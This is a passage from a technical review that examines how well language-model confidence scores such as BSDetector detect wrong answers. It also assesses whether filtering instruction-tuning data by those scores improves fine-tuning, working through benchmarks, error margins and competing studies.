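The mathematics results slightly overstate how well the method works. The answers being scored came from a plain prompt, with which GPT-3.5 Turbo got only 47.5% of the GSM8K problems right. The five samples came from a step-by-step prompt, which usually makes a model better at arithmetic, so the test largely compared answers produced without step-by-step reasoning to answers produced with it. When Chen and Mueller had the model produce five answers and kept the one with the highest score, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 47.5% to 69.4%, so the model could evidently solve many of the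 problems it had first got wrong. On CSQA, the same procedure raised accuracy only from 72.7% to 73.2%.

This asymmetry helps with filtering, since a developer can always check a target response against careful samples. But an AUROC of 0.951 obtained this way does not measure how well a model finds errors in its own careful work.

### Which parts matter

Chen and Mueller also changed one part of the method at a time. These are the AUROCs for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

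| Version | GSM8K | CSQA | SVAMP | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, 5 samples | 0.951 | 0.769 | 0.927 | 0.817 |
| 10 samples | 0.961 | 0.802 | 0.937 | 0.814 |
| No step-by-step prompt | 0.837 | 0.665 | 0.882 | 0.792 |
| NLI without exact match | 0.892 | 0.727 | 0.901 | 0.794 |
| Word overlap instead of NLI | 0.896 | 0.857 | 0.917 | 0.650 |
| Embeddings instead of NLI | 0.866 | 0.849 | 0.888 | 0.642 |

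Word overlap here is the number of words two answers share, divided by the number of different words across both. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Two texts count as similar if their embeddings point in a similar direction.

Without the step-by-step prompt, the full method scored 0.837 on GSM8K, compared with 0.831 for self-reflection alone. So sampling added little on that set until the model reasoned before answering.

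On CSQA, both of the cruder measures beat BSDetector, and word overlap beat it by 0.088, a larger difference than doubling the number of samples made on any dataset. This is probably because different options in a multiple-choice question need not contradict each other. If one answer is "library" and the other is "bookshop", an NLI model may well label them neutral, which BSDetector counts as agreement. Word overlap gives them a score of zero. Word overlap has the opposite weakness on TriviaQA, where "FDR" and "Franklin Roosevelt" name the same man but share no words. A developer whose dataset has short answers from a fixed list would do better to compare the answers directly.

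### How BSDetector compares with newer methods

The method's inventors ran these tests themselves, on models that are long out of date. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 estimators on TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval (a set of 164 programming problems with automatic tests). It used two small Qwen3 models, two small Llama 3.2 models and the much larger DeepSeek-V3. The models answered directly in one setting and reasoned step by step first in the other, which left out DeepSeek-V3.

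The estimators Deg and EigV did best overall. Both sample several answers and measure how similar those answers are. The table compares the AUROC of BSDetector and Deg.

| Questions and model | BSDetector, direct | Deg, direct | BSDetector, reasoning | Deg, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-4B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
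| TriviaQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| TriviaQA, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.58 | 0.57 | – | – |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 | 0.68 | – | – |

The 2023 result on mathematics holds up. With reasoning, BSDetector had the highest AUROC of all 21 estimators on GSM8K for each of the four models. The scored answers also came from step-by-step reasoning, which partly addresses the objection about hasty answers. The low GSM8K figures for direct answers are less informative than they seem, because the small models got almost everything wrong there. Averaged over all possible cut-offs, more than 92% of the direct answers that BSDetector would have kept were wrong.

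The trivia result does not hold up nearly as well. For the Llama models, BSDetector was close to chance, while Deg stayed above 0.8. SelfCheckGPT, which also compares an answer with samples, reached 0.80 and 0.83 for direct answers from the same two models, so that approach is probably not the problem. P(True), the self-assessment score from Kadavath and colleagues, reached only 0.52 and 0.49, so the Llama models were apparently poor at judging their own answers. But self-assessment makes up only 30% of BSDetector's score, which seems too little to explain the whole drop. The models may also have failed to follow BSDetector's rigid answer templates.

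On code, BSDetector's AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.63 in eight of nine combinations of model and setting, and 0.76 in the ninth, direct answers from Qwen3-4B. With 164 problems, each figure has a margin of about 0.05, so most are hard to tell from chance. Deg did no better, at 0.41 to 0.61.

Ou and colleagues also ranked the estimators by their average performance on seven measures, which cover calibration as well as ranking. For direct answers, BSDetector landed in the third tier, behind Deg and EigV and then the plain probability of the whole answer. The plain probability's high rank is surprising because token likelihood did so badly in 2023, but it suits short answers, and it dropped ten places once the models wrote out their reasoning. Ou and colleagues describe BSDetector as steadier across datasets than most of its rivals. That steadiness is hard to see in the direct answers from Qwen3-4B,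 where BSDetector's AUROC ranged from 0.37 to 0.76.

The ranking does not carry over directly to data filtering. EigV estimates how many different meanings the samples contain, so like semantic entropy it cannot score a particular target. Deg in its usual form has the same limitation. Another version of Deg scores a single response by its average similarity to the samples, but this is nearly the same as observed consistency. The comparison still shows that agreement among samples is a strong signal of correctness on trivia questions, and that self-reflection from a small model may add nothing to it.

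### Overconfidence

The poor results of self-reflection fit a wider pattern in which language models tend to state high confidence whether or not they are right. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100%. On GSM8K, the stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.51 for all three models, so it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4o was little better, at 0.53.

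The models' average AUROC over five question sets was slightly lower when they chose between high, medium and low confidence than when they gave percentages. BSDetector's three-way choice may still be worthwhile because it comes in a separate step after an explanation.

Some models' stated probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones better when the model reasons before answering. In the comparison by Ou and colleagues, the AUROC of Qwen3-4B's stated probabilities on GSM8K rose from 0.59 to 0.73 when the model reasoned first. The AUROC for both Llama models stayed below 0.5.

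Li and colleagues tried to train the problem away. Their method takes the probability $q_i$ that the model gives to stating each possible confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1, and minimises

$$\text{loss} = \sum_i q_i\,(c_i - y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the model states 99% and is wrong, the loss is about 0.98. If it states 5% and is wrong, the loss is 0.0025.

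This loss rewards honesty. Suppose the model is right with probability $\eta$ on a certain kind of question and always states confidence $p$. Its expected loss is

$$\eta(1-p)^2 + (1-\eta)p^2 = (p-\eta)^2 + \eta(1-\eta),$$

which is lowest when $p = \eta$. A model that is right 70% of the time does best by saying 70%.

Training used 2,000 questions and took about four minutes on four graphics processors. The table shows averages over five question sets, four of which were not used in training. Lower values of expected calibration error (ECE) are better.

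| Source of the answers | Source of the confidence | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Same model, untrained | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Same model, trained | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Same model, untrained | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Same model, trained | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Ministral-8B | Same model, untrained | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Ministral-8B | Same model, trained | 0.68 | 0.19 |
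| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.10 |

For Llama, the calibration error fell by more than half, but AUROC rose by only 0.08. Filtering depends mostly on ranking, which AUROC measures, so it benefits less than the drop in calibration error suggests. An AUROC of 0.67 to 0.69 is still too low for stated confidence to be much use as a filter on its own, though it could be a better second signal than stated confidence from a model without this training. The training also requires questions with known answers, which many instruction datasets lack.

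### Errors that a model repeats every time

Sampling and self-reflection both miss mistakes that a model makes every time and then judges correct. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that these self-consistent errors stay as frequent, or become more frequent, as models get larger. All four representative kinds of error detection it tested, including some that do not rely on consistency, had clear trouble with them. Detection improved when a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, drew on a second model as well as the one that gave the answer.

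A little arithmetic shows how much damage these errors can do. AUROC is an average over the wrong answers, so it splits by type of error. If a fraction $f$ of the wrong answers are self-consistent, then

$$\text{AUROC} = (1-f)\,A_{\text{varying}} + f\,A_{\text{repeated}},$$

where the two $A$ terms are the AUROCs for errors that vary between samples and for errors that repeat. Suppose the score catches varying errors well, with an AUROC of 0.95, and cannot tell repeated errors from right answers at all, which gives 0.5. If a tenth of the errors repeat, the total is 0.905. If half of them do, it is 0.725. A model could therefore get better at answering questions while its confidence score got worse at finding the errors that remain, simply because the easy errors had gone.

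Repeated errors may explain the results for DeepSeek-V3 on trivia, but Ou and colleagues did not count them, so other explanations are possible. DeepSeek-V3 was the strongest model they tested, and all seven estimators they ran on it had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.58 on trivia. They conclude that the estimators separate right answers from wrong ones better for DeepSeek-V3 than for the smaller models on trivia and mathematics. On trivia, measures that rise when a model answers more questions correctly support that conclusion, but AUROC was lower for DeepSeek-V3 than for the smaller models. DeepSeek-V3 dates from December 2024, and if repeated errors are the cause, the problem could be worse for the stronger models that developers fine-tune now.

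The filter can also remove good pairs when the model is confident in a wrong answer. A target that corrects the mistake gets a low score because every sampled answer contradicts it, so the filter may discard it. That could be worse than keeping a target that repeats the mistake, since pairs that correct such mistakes are among the most useful a dataset can contain.

### Long responses

The answers in all the question sets above are plainly right or wrong, and all except the programs are short. But much instruction data consists of essays, explanations and advice. Kang and colleagues consider long answers more important in practice than short ones, and say researchers have studied them too little.

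Observed consistency works poorly here because two good long responses may neither match nor contradict each other. For example, one essay on the causes of the First World War might discuss alliances and another naval rivalry. If the NLI model labels them neutral, their similarity is high. But a third essay that invents a treaty may also score high, because the other two never mention the treaty and so don't contradict it. If the model instead treats differences of emphasis as contradictions, all three essays score low. In both cases the scores don't separate the good essays from the bad one, and the exact-match term doesn't help because it is zero for every pair.

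It is also less clear what a score for the whole response should mean. If an essay makes 20 claims and each has an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. Most such essays are fairly good even though they usually contain an error. The developer can split the response into claims and score each separately, but then has to decide how many doubtful claims make a bad pair. This also takes more computation, since comparing 20 claims with five samples in both orders requires 200 NLI comparisons, against ten for the whole response.

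Self-reflection does not depend on matching, so it should handle longer texts better, but models judge them imprecisely. Chen and Mueller had GPT-4 rate article summaries as bad, fair, good or excellent, and compared its ratings with people's. With the labels scored from 1 to 4, the mean squared error was 0.707, so the typical error was 0.84 points, or nearly one category.

The results on code may reflect the same difficulty. Two correct programs can differ in variable names and method, and an NLI model trained on ordinary sentences may not classify them as equivalent. Self-assessment was also unreliable on code. In the direct setting of Ou and colleagues, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.70 and 0.64 for the two Qwen3 models, but 0.36 and 0.53 for the two Llama models.

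### From a model's own answers to a dataset's

Nearly all of these tests measure how well confidence scores separate a model's own right answers from its wrong ones. A data filter scores responses the model didn't write, and the scores may be more or less reliable there. Some noise in real datasets should be much easier to spot than a model's own mistakes, such as a remark about strawberries in response to a translation request. Models rarely make errors like that, so these tests don't show whether the scores would catch them. Other noise is harder to spot, such as an expert's small slip on a subject where the base model is weak.

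Two experiments come closer to the filter's task. Chen and Mueller found that GPT-4 was correct 83.7% of the time when judging whether Text-Davinci-003's trivia answers were right. About 70% of the answers were right, so a judge that approved all of them would have been correct about 70% of the time. In the other experiment, the trained Llama model judged GPT-4o's answers with an average AUROC of 0.63, which is better than GPT-4o's own stated confidence but still weak.

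For a filter, the most useful measures are precision and recall. Precision is the share of removed pairs that are really bad, and recall is the share of bad pairs that the filter removes. AUROC does not determine either, but a simple model gives an idea of the sizes. Suppose the scores of right and wrong responses follow two bell curves of equal width, whose centres lie $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

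$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. A cut-off that sacrifices 10% of the right pairs catches a share $\Phi(d - 1.28)$ of the wrong ones.

| AUROC | Recall | Precision with 20% noise | Precision with 5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 85% | 68% | 31% |
| 0.77 | 41% | 50% | 18% |
| 0.60 | 18% | 31% | 9% |

These figures are only a rough guide, because BSDetector's scores move in steps and do not form bell curves. They suggest that at an AUROC of 0.77, the method's result on CSQA, a filter that discards a tenth of the good data would miss more than half of the bad. With 5% noise, the filter would discard two good pairs for every bad one even in the best row.

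Measuring precision and recall directly requires a dataset in which people have marked the bad pairs, and marking them reliably takes a lot of work. For the benchmark in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024), the researchers wrote nine pages of instructions and spent about two weeks training the annotators, even though the tasks already defined errors in detail. *DONKII* (Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark for instruction-tuning data itself, built from three datasets in which experts and semi-automatic methods had marked the errors. All three contained clear errors, and how well a detector found them depended heavily on the method and on the size of the model behind it.

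## Does fine-tuning on the high-scoring examples give a better model?

A score that ranks pairs well may still not be worth using, because the filter removes good training data along with the bad. Chen and Mueller tested this by fine-tuning models with and without the filter in *Automated Data Curation for Robust Language Model Fine-Tuning* (March 2024). They corrupted 20% of the training pairs in each of three datasets, scored every pair with the base model, deleted the lower-scoring half and fine-tuned on the rest. Their pipeline, CLEAR, can also replace poor targets with better ones, but the results here come from deletion alone.

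### The experiment

Two of the datasets, SQuAD and DROP, test reading. SQuAD has questions about Wikipedia articles, and each answer is a short stretch of the article's text. DROP's questions also require some counting, sorting or arithmetic. Chen and Mueller corrupted pairs in both datasets by replacing the target with a random sentence from the passage. The third dataset consists of emails, which the model has to sort into seven themes, with the wording of the response depending on the email's length. For this dataset, they swapped targets at random between emails. They did not corrupt any of the three test sets.

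Of these two kinds of corruption, the full sentences are easier to find. Most targets are a few words or a number, so a filter could catch a full sentence without knowing the right answer. Dropping every target longer than ten words might have caught most of these sentences, though Chen and Mueller did not try this. A swapped email target looks just like a correct one, so the filter can recognise it only by judging which theme fits the email.

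Corruption also leaves some pairs acceptable by chance. If the seven themes were equally common, one swap in seven would leave the theme correct. In a passage of five sentences, a random sentence would contain the answer to a SQuAD question about one time in five.

Chen and Mueller fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat for three passes over the data, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service. Each model scored its own training data, so the filtering did not rely on a stronger model. A test response counted as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

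| Dataset and model | Untuned | Tuned on all pairs | Tuned on high-scoring half | Change from filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, Llama-2 | 51.85 | 49.86 | 59.86 | +10.0 |
| SQuAD, GPT-3.5 | 66.65 | 64.50 | 81.51 | +17.0 |
| Emails, Llama-2 | 3.50 | 50.67 | 49.67 | −1.0 |
| Emails, GPT-3.5 | 23.25 | 43.00 | 46.67 | +3.7 |
| DROP, Llama-2 | 16.80 | 44.70 | 47.40 | +2.7 |
| DROP, GPT-3.5 | 33.40 | 56.80 | 71.70 | +14.9 |

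Filtering raised accuracy in five of the six cases and lowered it slightly in the sixth, Llama-2 on emails. Chen and Mueller overlook this exception when they write that the filtered half gives better results than the full dataset.

On SQuAD, fine-tuning on all the pairs made both models slightly worse. Fine-tuning on the filtered pairs raised accuracy above that of the untuned models by 8 points for Llama-2 and 15 points for GPT-3.5. On the other two datasets, the models learned a great deal even from the corrupted data, and part of what they learned was formatting. Responses had to be in JSON, a structured text format, and only 2% of the untuned Llama-2's email responses were valid JSON, compared with over 99% after fine-tuning.

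Exact-match scoring may overstate the gains on SQuAD and DROP. A model that has learned to quote whole sentences gets no credit, even when the sentence contains the answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a return to short answers rather than better reading comprehension. JSON errors explain little of the improvement, at least for GPT-3.5, whose responses on DROP were all valid with and without filtering.

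Filtering roughly helps more when the base model is already better at the task. With the six cases ordered by accuracy before tuning, from 3.5% to 66.65%, the changes from filtering are −1.0, +2.7, +3.7, +14.9, +10.0 and +17.0 points. We would expect this because the score is built on the model's own answers, and a model that cannot sort the emails has little basis for spotting a wrong theme. But there are only six cases, and the emails also had a different kind of corruption, so the pattern may have another cause.

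Chen and Mueller also compare their models with GPT-4, the strongest model available to them at the time, prompted with three worked examples. GPT-3.5 trained on the filtered half beat GPT-4 on SQuAD (81.5% against 80.1%) and DROP (71.7% against 46.1%), but did worse on emails (46.7% against 49.75%).

### What a median cut removes

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs and 200 of them are bad. The median cut removes the 500 lowest-scoring pairs. Even if a perfect scorer puts all 200 bad pairs in that half, the filter also discards 300 of the 800 good ones. If the scorer puts only 160 of the bad pairs there, the filter discards 340 good ones and leaves 40 bad ones among the remaining 500, which is 8% noise.

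In general, let $\pi$ be the share of pairs that are bad, $q$ the share of the data that the filter removes, and $r$ its recall, the share of bad pairs that it removes. Then

$$\text{noise left} = \frac{\pi(1-r)}{1-q}, \qquad \text{share of good pairs lost} = \frac{q-\pi r}{1-\pi}.$$

In the example, $\pi = 0.2$, $q = 0.5$ and $r = 0.8$. After filtering, the share of bad pairs in the remaining data is $0.2 \times 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.08$, and the share of good pairs lost is $(0.5 - 0.16)/0.8 = 0.425$. If the scores are unrelated to whether a pair is bad, the filter removes bad pairs at the same rate as good ones, so $r = q$ and the noise stays at $\pi$.

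If a fraction $\pi$ of the data is bad and the filter removes a smaller fraction $q$, even a perfect scorer leaves a noise rate of $(\pi - q)/(1 - q)$. For example, if 70% of the examples are bad, removing the lower-scoring half still leaves at least 40% noise.

If the scores of good and bad pairs again follow two bell curves of equal width, AUROC determines how many bad pairs fall below the median. The table assumes 1,000 pairs, 200 of them bad.

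| AUROC | Bad pairs removed | Good pairs removed | Noise left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 200 | 300 | 0% |
| 0.95 | 196 | 304 | 1% |
| 0.77 | 161 | 339 | 8% |
| 0.60 | 123 | 377 | 15% |
| 0.50 | 100 | 400 | 20% |

So a median cut removes most of the noise even with a mediocre score, such as the 0.77 that BSDetector reached on multiple-choice commonsense questions, because it removes half the data, including many good pairs. With the same score, removing only the lowest 200 pairs would discard 94 bad pairs and 106 good ones. That would leave 800 pairs instead of 500, with 13% noise.

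The better cutoff depends on how much the model still has to learn from extra data. A median cutoff keeps 25,000 of 50,000 pairs, which may be plenty for a narrow task, but only 500 of 1,000, which may be too few. Chen and Mueller tested only the median and do not state the size of their training sets, so their results don't help in choosing a cutoff for a given amount of data.

The median cut also fits poorly with Chen and Mueller's description of CLEAR. They warn that filtering too much leaves a model with less to learn from, and write that the pipeline removes only pairs it confidently identifies as low-quality. But a median cut removes half the pairs even from a clean dataset. With 20% noise, at least 60% of the removed pairs are good, and with 5% noise, at least 90% are. An absolute cut-off would avoid this, but only if the scores were well calibrated.

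The good pairs that the filter removes are those where the base model gave a different response a higher probability or had low confidence in the given one. The model may learn the most from these pairs.

### The scores or the smaller dataset?

Filtering makes the training data cleaner and halves its size. To separate these effects, Chen and Mueller also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on a random half of each dataset, which has about the same noise rate as the whole, and separately on the half that GPT-3.5 rated highest by direct scoring. They ran neither control for Llama-2.

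| Training data for GPT-3.5 | SQuAD | Emails | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 64.5 | 43.0 | 56.8 |
| Random half | 62.9 | 43.0 | 65.2 |
| Half with highest direct scores | 78.4 | 39.7 | 73.0 |
| Half with highest confidence scores | 81.5 | 46.7 | 71.7 |

On SQuAD, the whole gain came from choosing examples by confidence. Training on a random half of the data lowered performance by 1.6 points, while training on the half chosen by confidence gave a result 18.6 points higher than the random half. On emails, training on a random half made no difference, and choosing the half by confidence added 3.7 points.

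The DROP result is harder to explain. Deleting half the pairs at random raised accuracy by 8.4 points, even though it did not change the noise rate. Selecting pairs by confidence added a further 6.5 points, so more than half of the 14.9-point gain in the main table did not depend on the confidence scores. A smaller training set may have given the model less opportunity to memorise bad targets, but then random deletion should also have helped on SQuAD, which had the same kind of corruption. The training settings may have changed with the size of the dataset, but OpenAI does not disclose how its service trains a model. The model trained on all the DROP pairs may also have scored low by chance.

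On DROP, direct scoring came out 1.3 points ahead of confidence, which contradicts Chen and Mueller's statement that confidence "either matches or exceeds" direct scoring and random selection across all datasets. Their statement is correct for random selection.

Direct scoring did well on the two reading datasets, probably because a random sentence is an obviously poor reply to a question, so a judge of general quality gives it a low score. On emails, it did worse than random choice, perhaps because a response with the wrong theme can be just as complete and well organised as one with the right theme. A five-point scale also produces many ties. If most pairs get a 4, the median is also 4, and choosing which of those pairs to keep requires some criterion other than the score.

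### How much could be chance

Chen and Mueller do not report the sizes of their test sets, but the percentages allow an estimate. Every figure for DROP is a multiple of 0.1, which fits 1,000 questions. The fine-tuned models' accuracies on emails are all multiples of a third of a percentage point, which fits 300 emails. Most of the SQuAD figures are multiples of 0.05, which fits 2,000 questions, although a few, such as 81.51, are not.

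For two models with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ test questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

The margin of error is about 3 points on SQuAD, 4 on DROP and 8 on emails. Because the models answered the same questions, comparing them question by question could narrow these margins, but that would require the individual results.

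In the main table, the changes for both models on SQuAD and for GPT-3.5 on DROP are well outside these margins. The other three changes are within them. Llama-2's fall on emails amounts to three emails out of 300, so it is no evidence that filtering did harm. GPT-3.5's rise on the same dataset amounts to 11 emails.

The margins also change the comparison with direct scoring. Direct scoring's lead on DROP is too small to be meaningful, so the two methods loosely match there. Chen and Mueller call the advantage of confidence on emails significant, but at 7 points, or 21 emails, it falls just short of the margin. Confidence has a lead larger than the margin only on SQuAD, where it leads by 3.1 points.

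The untuned models' percentages are multiples of 0.25, which fits a test set of 400 emails instead of 300. The fine-tuned models and GPT-4 were apparently tested on different sets of emails, so a 3-point gap between them is weak evidence that either is better.

None of this accounts for variation between training runs, which can be much larger. Chen and Mueller report one run of each model. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, changing only the random seed moved Llama-2's accuracy by almost 70 points, although 40% of the labels had been flipped. The 8.4-point jump from deleting random DROP pairs suggests that Chen and Mueller's runs varied too. If so, the 6.5 points that filtering by confidence added on DROP may only reflect that variation. The 18.6-point gain on SQuAD is harder to explain this way, especially as Llama-2 also gained 10 points there.

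Chen and Mueller could have made two other useful comparisons without new data. They knew which pairs they had corrupted, so they could have counted how many fell below the median. That count would have given the filter's recall directly, whereas accuracy after fine-tuning also depends on the loss of good pairs and on luck. They could also have trained a model on the 80% of pairs they had left intact, to show how much of the damage the filter repaired and whether a filter with perfect scores and a better cut-off would have done much better.

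### SelfSelect

An experiment by Luo and colleagues seems to contradict CLEAR's results. One baseline for their repair method is SelfSelect, which the main text of their paper describes only as an LLM-based denoising method. Their published code lists a script for it as "Self-selection utilities", which suggests that the model picks which of its own training pairs to keep. But neither description explains how the model judges a pair or how many it drops, so SelfSelect may work quite differently from BSDetector.

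Luo and colleagues ran the tests with Llama-3.1-8B and five datasets: MMLU, DROP, ARC (exam questions), PubMedQA (biomedical research) and FPB (classifying financial news as positive, negative or neutral). They added noise to 30, 50 or 70% of the training data. In the table, "all" means plain fine-tuning on the noisy data.

| Dataset | Untuned | 30% noise, all | 30%, SelfSelect | 50% noise, all | 50%, SelfSelect | 70% noise, all | 70%, SelfSelect |
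|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.3 | 59.5 | 59.1 | 47.5 | 53.4 | 37.3 | 44.0 |
| ARC | 82.7 | 70.7 | 76.8 | 61.7 | 72.1 | 47.5 | 62.6 |
| PubMedQA | 72.0 | 66.4 | 57.8 | 36.7 | 46.0 | 32.8 | 22.6 |
| DROP | 87.2 | 85.3 | 86.2 | 78.6 | 78.8 | 66.4 | 64.4 |
| FPB | 75.5 | 79.7 | 79.8 | 58.4 | 58.4 | 34.9 | 32.0 |

In Luo and colleagues' results, SelfSelect did better than plain fine-tuning in nine of the 15 cases, worse in five and the same in one, and it was ahead by 2 points on average. These figures do not support their statement that SelfSelect did worse, or their conclusion that language models cannot effectively identify noise.

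The average combines very different results across datasets. On ARC, SelfSelect gained 6 to 15 points, and its model trained on 50% noise (72.1%) beat the plain model trained on 30% noise (70.7%). That would be hard to explain unless the model had recognised many of the wrong answers. MMLU showed a similar but smaller effect at the two higher noise rates. SelfSelect gained almost nothing on DROP and FPB, and its results on PubMedQA ranged from 9 points better to 10 points worse.

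The worst result, 22.6% on PubMedQA, is below what random guessing among the dataset's three answers (yes, no and maybe) would give. If the noise replaced right answers with either wrong one at random, then at a rate of 70% each wrong answer would get 35% of the labels and the right one only 30%, so a model that learned the most common label would learn a wrong one. A filter would only have to bring the noise below two-thirds to make the right answer the most common again. SelfSelect apparently did not do that, so the pessimism of Luo and colleagues looks justified for this dataset.

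SelfSelect compares less well with the untuned model. It did better in only one of the 15 cases, FPB with 30% noise, where plain fine-tuning did just as well. In the other 14, it would have been better not to fine-tune at all. In CLEAR's experiment, by contrast, models tuned on filtered data beat their untuned versions every time. The noise there was lower, and the older models had more to learn from the data. Llama-3.1 already scored 87.2% on the DROP test that Luo and colleagues used, so fine-tuning had little room to improve it and noisy data could make it much worse.

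The repair method is also evidence that a model can recognise some noise. It first compares each target with two answers from the model, one given directly and one after rounds of step-by-step reasoning, and flags the pair if they are inconsistent. This is close to observed consistency with two samples. When Luo and colleagues removed this check, accuracy with 30% noise fell from 68.2% to 65.3% on MMLU and from 84.9% to 82.7% on ARC, which eliminated the method's entire advantage over the untuned model. The method then replaces the flagged targets, so these figures do not isolate the effect of filtering, but its later steps evidently rely on the model's disagreement with the data being informative.

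### Newer models and natural errors

No one seems to have published a repeat of CLEAR's filtering experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest tests train the model differently or use noise from a different source, and their results conflict.

*CoT-Self-Instruct*, a Meta study by Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), used a rule much like observed consistency on mathematics and other reasoning problems. A model writes a new problem and its answer, then solves the problem several times without seeing that answer. The filter drops the problem if the most common solution differs from the original answer. The researchers report that this filtering improved the models they trained, which started from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.

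It also worked better than a filter that ignores the written answer, takes the most common solution as the target, and drops the problem if that solution gets less than half the votes. This supports scoring the target itself and not just the agreement among samples. However, Yu and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own solutions and the target is used only to determine which ones earn a reward. A wrong target then penalises every correct solution, so removing it may matter more than it does when the model learns from a long worked solution that contains a mistake. They did not use the rule for open-ended prompts.

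*OpenThoughts* (2025) used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which makes its test closer to CLEAR's, and found no benefit. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, wrote 63,200 solutions to mathematics problems. For each of several filters, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 of the solutions the filter kept. They also trained one model on a random half of the solutions and one on all of them. Scores are averages in per cent, with standard errors of 0.4 to 0.5 points over all eight benchmarks and about 1 point over the mathematics ones.

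| Solutions used for training | Number | All eight benchmarks | Mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63,200 | 41.9 | 65.6 |
| Random half | 31,600 | 41.6 | 64.8 |
| Shortest | 31,600 | 41.1 | 63.7 |
| Verified by a GPT model | 31,600 | 40.0 | 61.4 |

Training on solutions that a GPT model had verified gave a worse result than training on a random half of the data, by 1.6 points overall and 3.4 points in mathematics. Both differences are about two and a half standard errors. Filtering by majority agreement did not beat training on all the data. An earlier version of the dataset had excluded solutions with wrong answers, but after these tests the researchers stopped filtering answers altogether.

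One likely reason is that a long solution with a wrong answer still teaches a model most of what a correct one does. Another is that verified solutions are more likely to come from easy problems, so the filter may have removed the harder ones. In the same project, the best way to choose coding questions was to keep those that a model rated most difficult. The errors also came from DeepSeek-R1 itself, so they were probably rarer and less obvious than errors made by replacing answers with random sentences.

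Experiments with classifiers, which take less compute, show the same contrast between artificial and natural noise. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) trained a classifier in each of 22 settings with noisy labels, used it to flag suspect examples in its training set, removed them and trained again with the same configuration and seed. Accuracy rose in all 22, by 11.5 points on average. Removing the same number of examples at random changed accuracy by between −1.7 and +1.8 points, so the gain came from the choice of examples to remove.

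They also ran the comparison on clean labels, a test that CLEAR lacks. The method flagged at most 1.2% of these examples, and removing the flagged ones changed accuracy by at most 0.13 points. A filter whose removal rate depends on the data does little damage when few labels are wrong, whereas a median cut always removes half the data.

Results were less encouraging for natural errors. Shevchenko and Bruches (2026), in *Data filtering methods for training language models*, tested two filters on three Russian datasets with their original human labels. They used a small model of the BERT family, which classifies text but does not write it. One filter was confident learning. The other, dataset cartography, trains a model for ten passes over the data and flags examples whose labels it consistently gives a low probability. The table compares models trained on the filtered data with models trained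 on all the data and with models trained after the same number of examples was removed at random. Differences are in F1, averaged over the classes, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Dataset and training examples | Filter | Removed | Against all data | Against random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions, 49,123 | Confident learning | 3.8% | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Emotions, 49,123 | Cartography | 9.3% | −0.9 | +0.2 |
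| Acceptable grammar, 8,524 | Confident learning | 18.4% | −3.7 | +1.7 |
| Acceptable grammar, 8,524 | Cartography | 14.5% | −2.0 | +1.4 |
| Entailment, 2,337 | Confident learning | 35.5% | +1.3 | +13.5 |
| Entailment, 2,337 | Cartography | 11.0% | 0.0 | +5.9 |

The filters beat random removal in five of the six comparisons, so they tended to remove worse examples than chance would. But only one filtered model beat the model trained on everything. Shevchenko and Bruches conclude that filtering does not help on large datasets with few errors, but that confident learning helps on small ones with many. The evidence for the latter is thin, because the gain of 1.3 points comes from a single run and is roughly four more correct answers on a test set of about 290. A filter can clearly beat random removal and still do worse than no filter, so it needs to be compared with training on the full dataset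 as well as on a random half.

The grammar dataset shows how a filter can cause this kind of harm. Most of its sentences are acceptable, and the model has to pick out the minority that are not. Of the 1,567 examples that confident learning removed, 1,289 came from that minority, as did 1,160 of the 1,234 that cartography removed. Some of those labels were surely wrong, but a model that has seen few unacceptable sentences will also give low confidence to correct labels on them. Developers who filter by confidence can check for this problem by comparing the mix of labels, topics or tasks before and after filtering.

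## Can low-scoring examples be corrected instead of removed?

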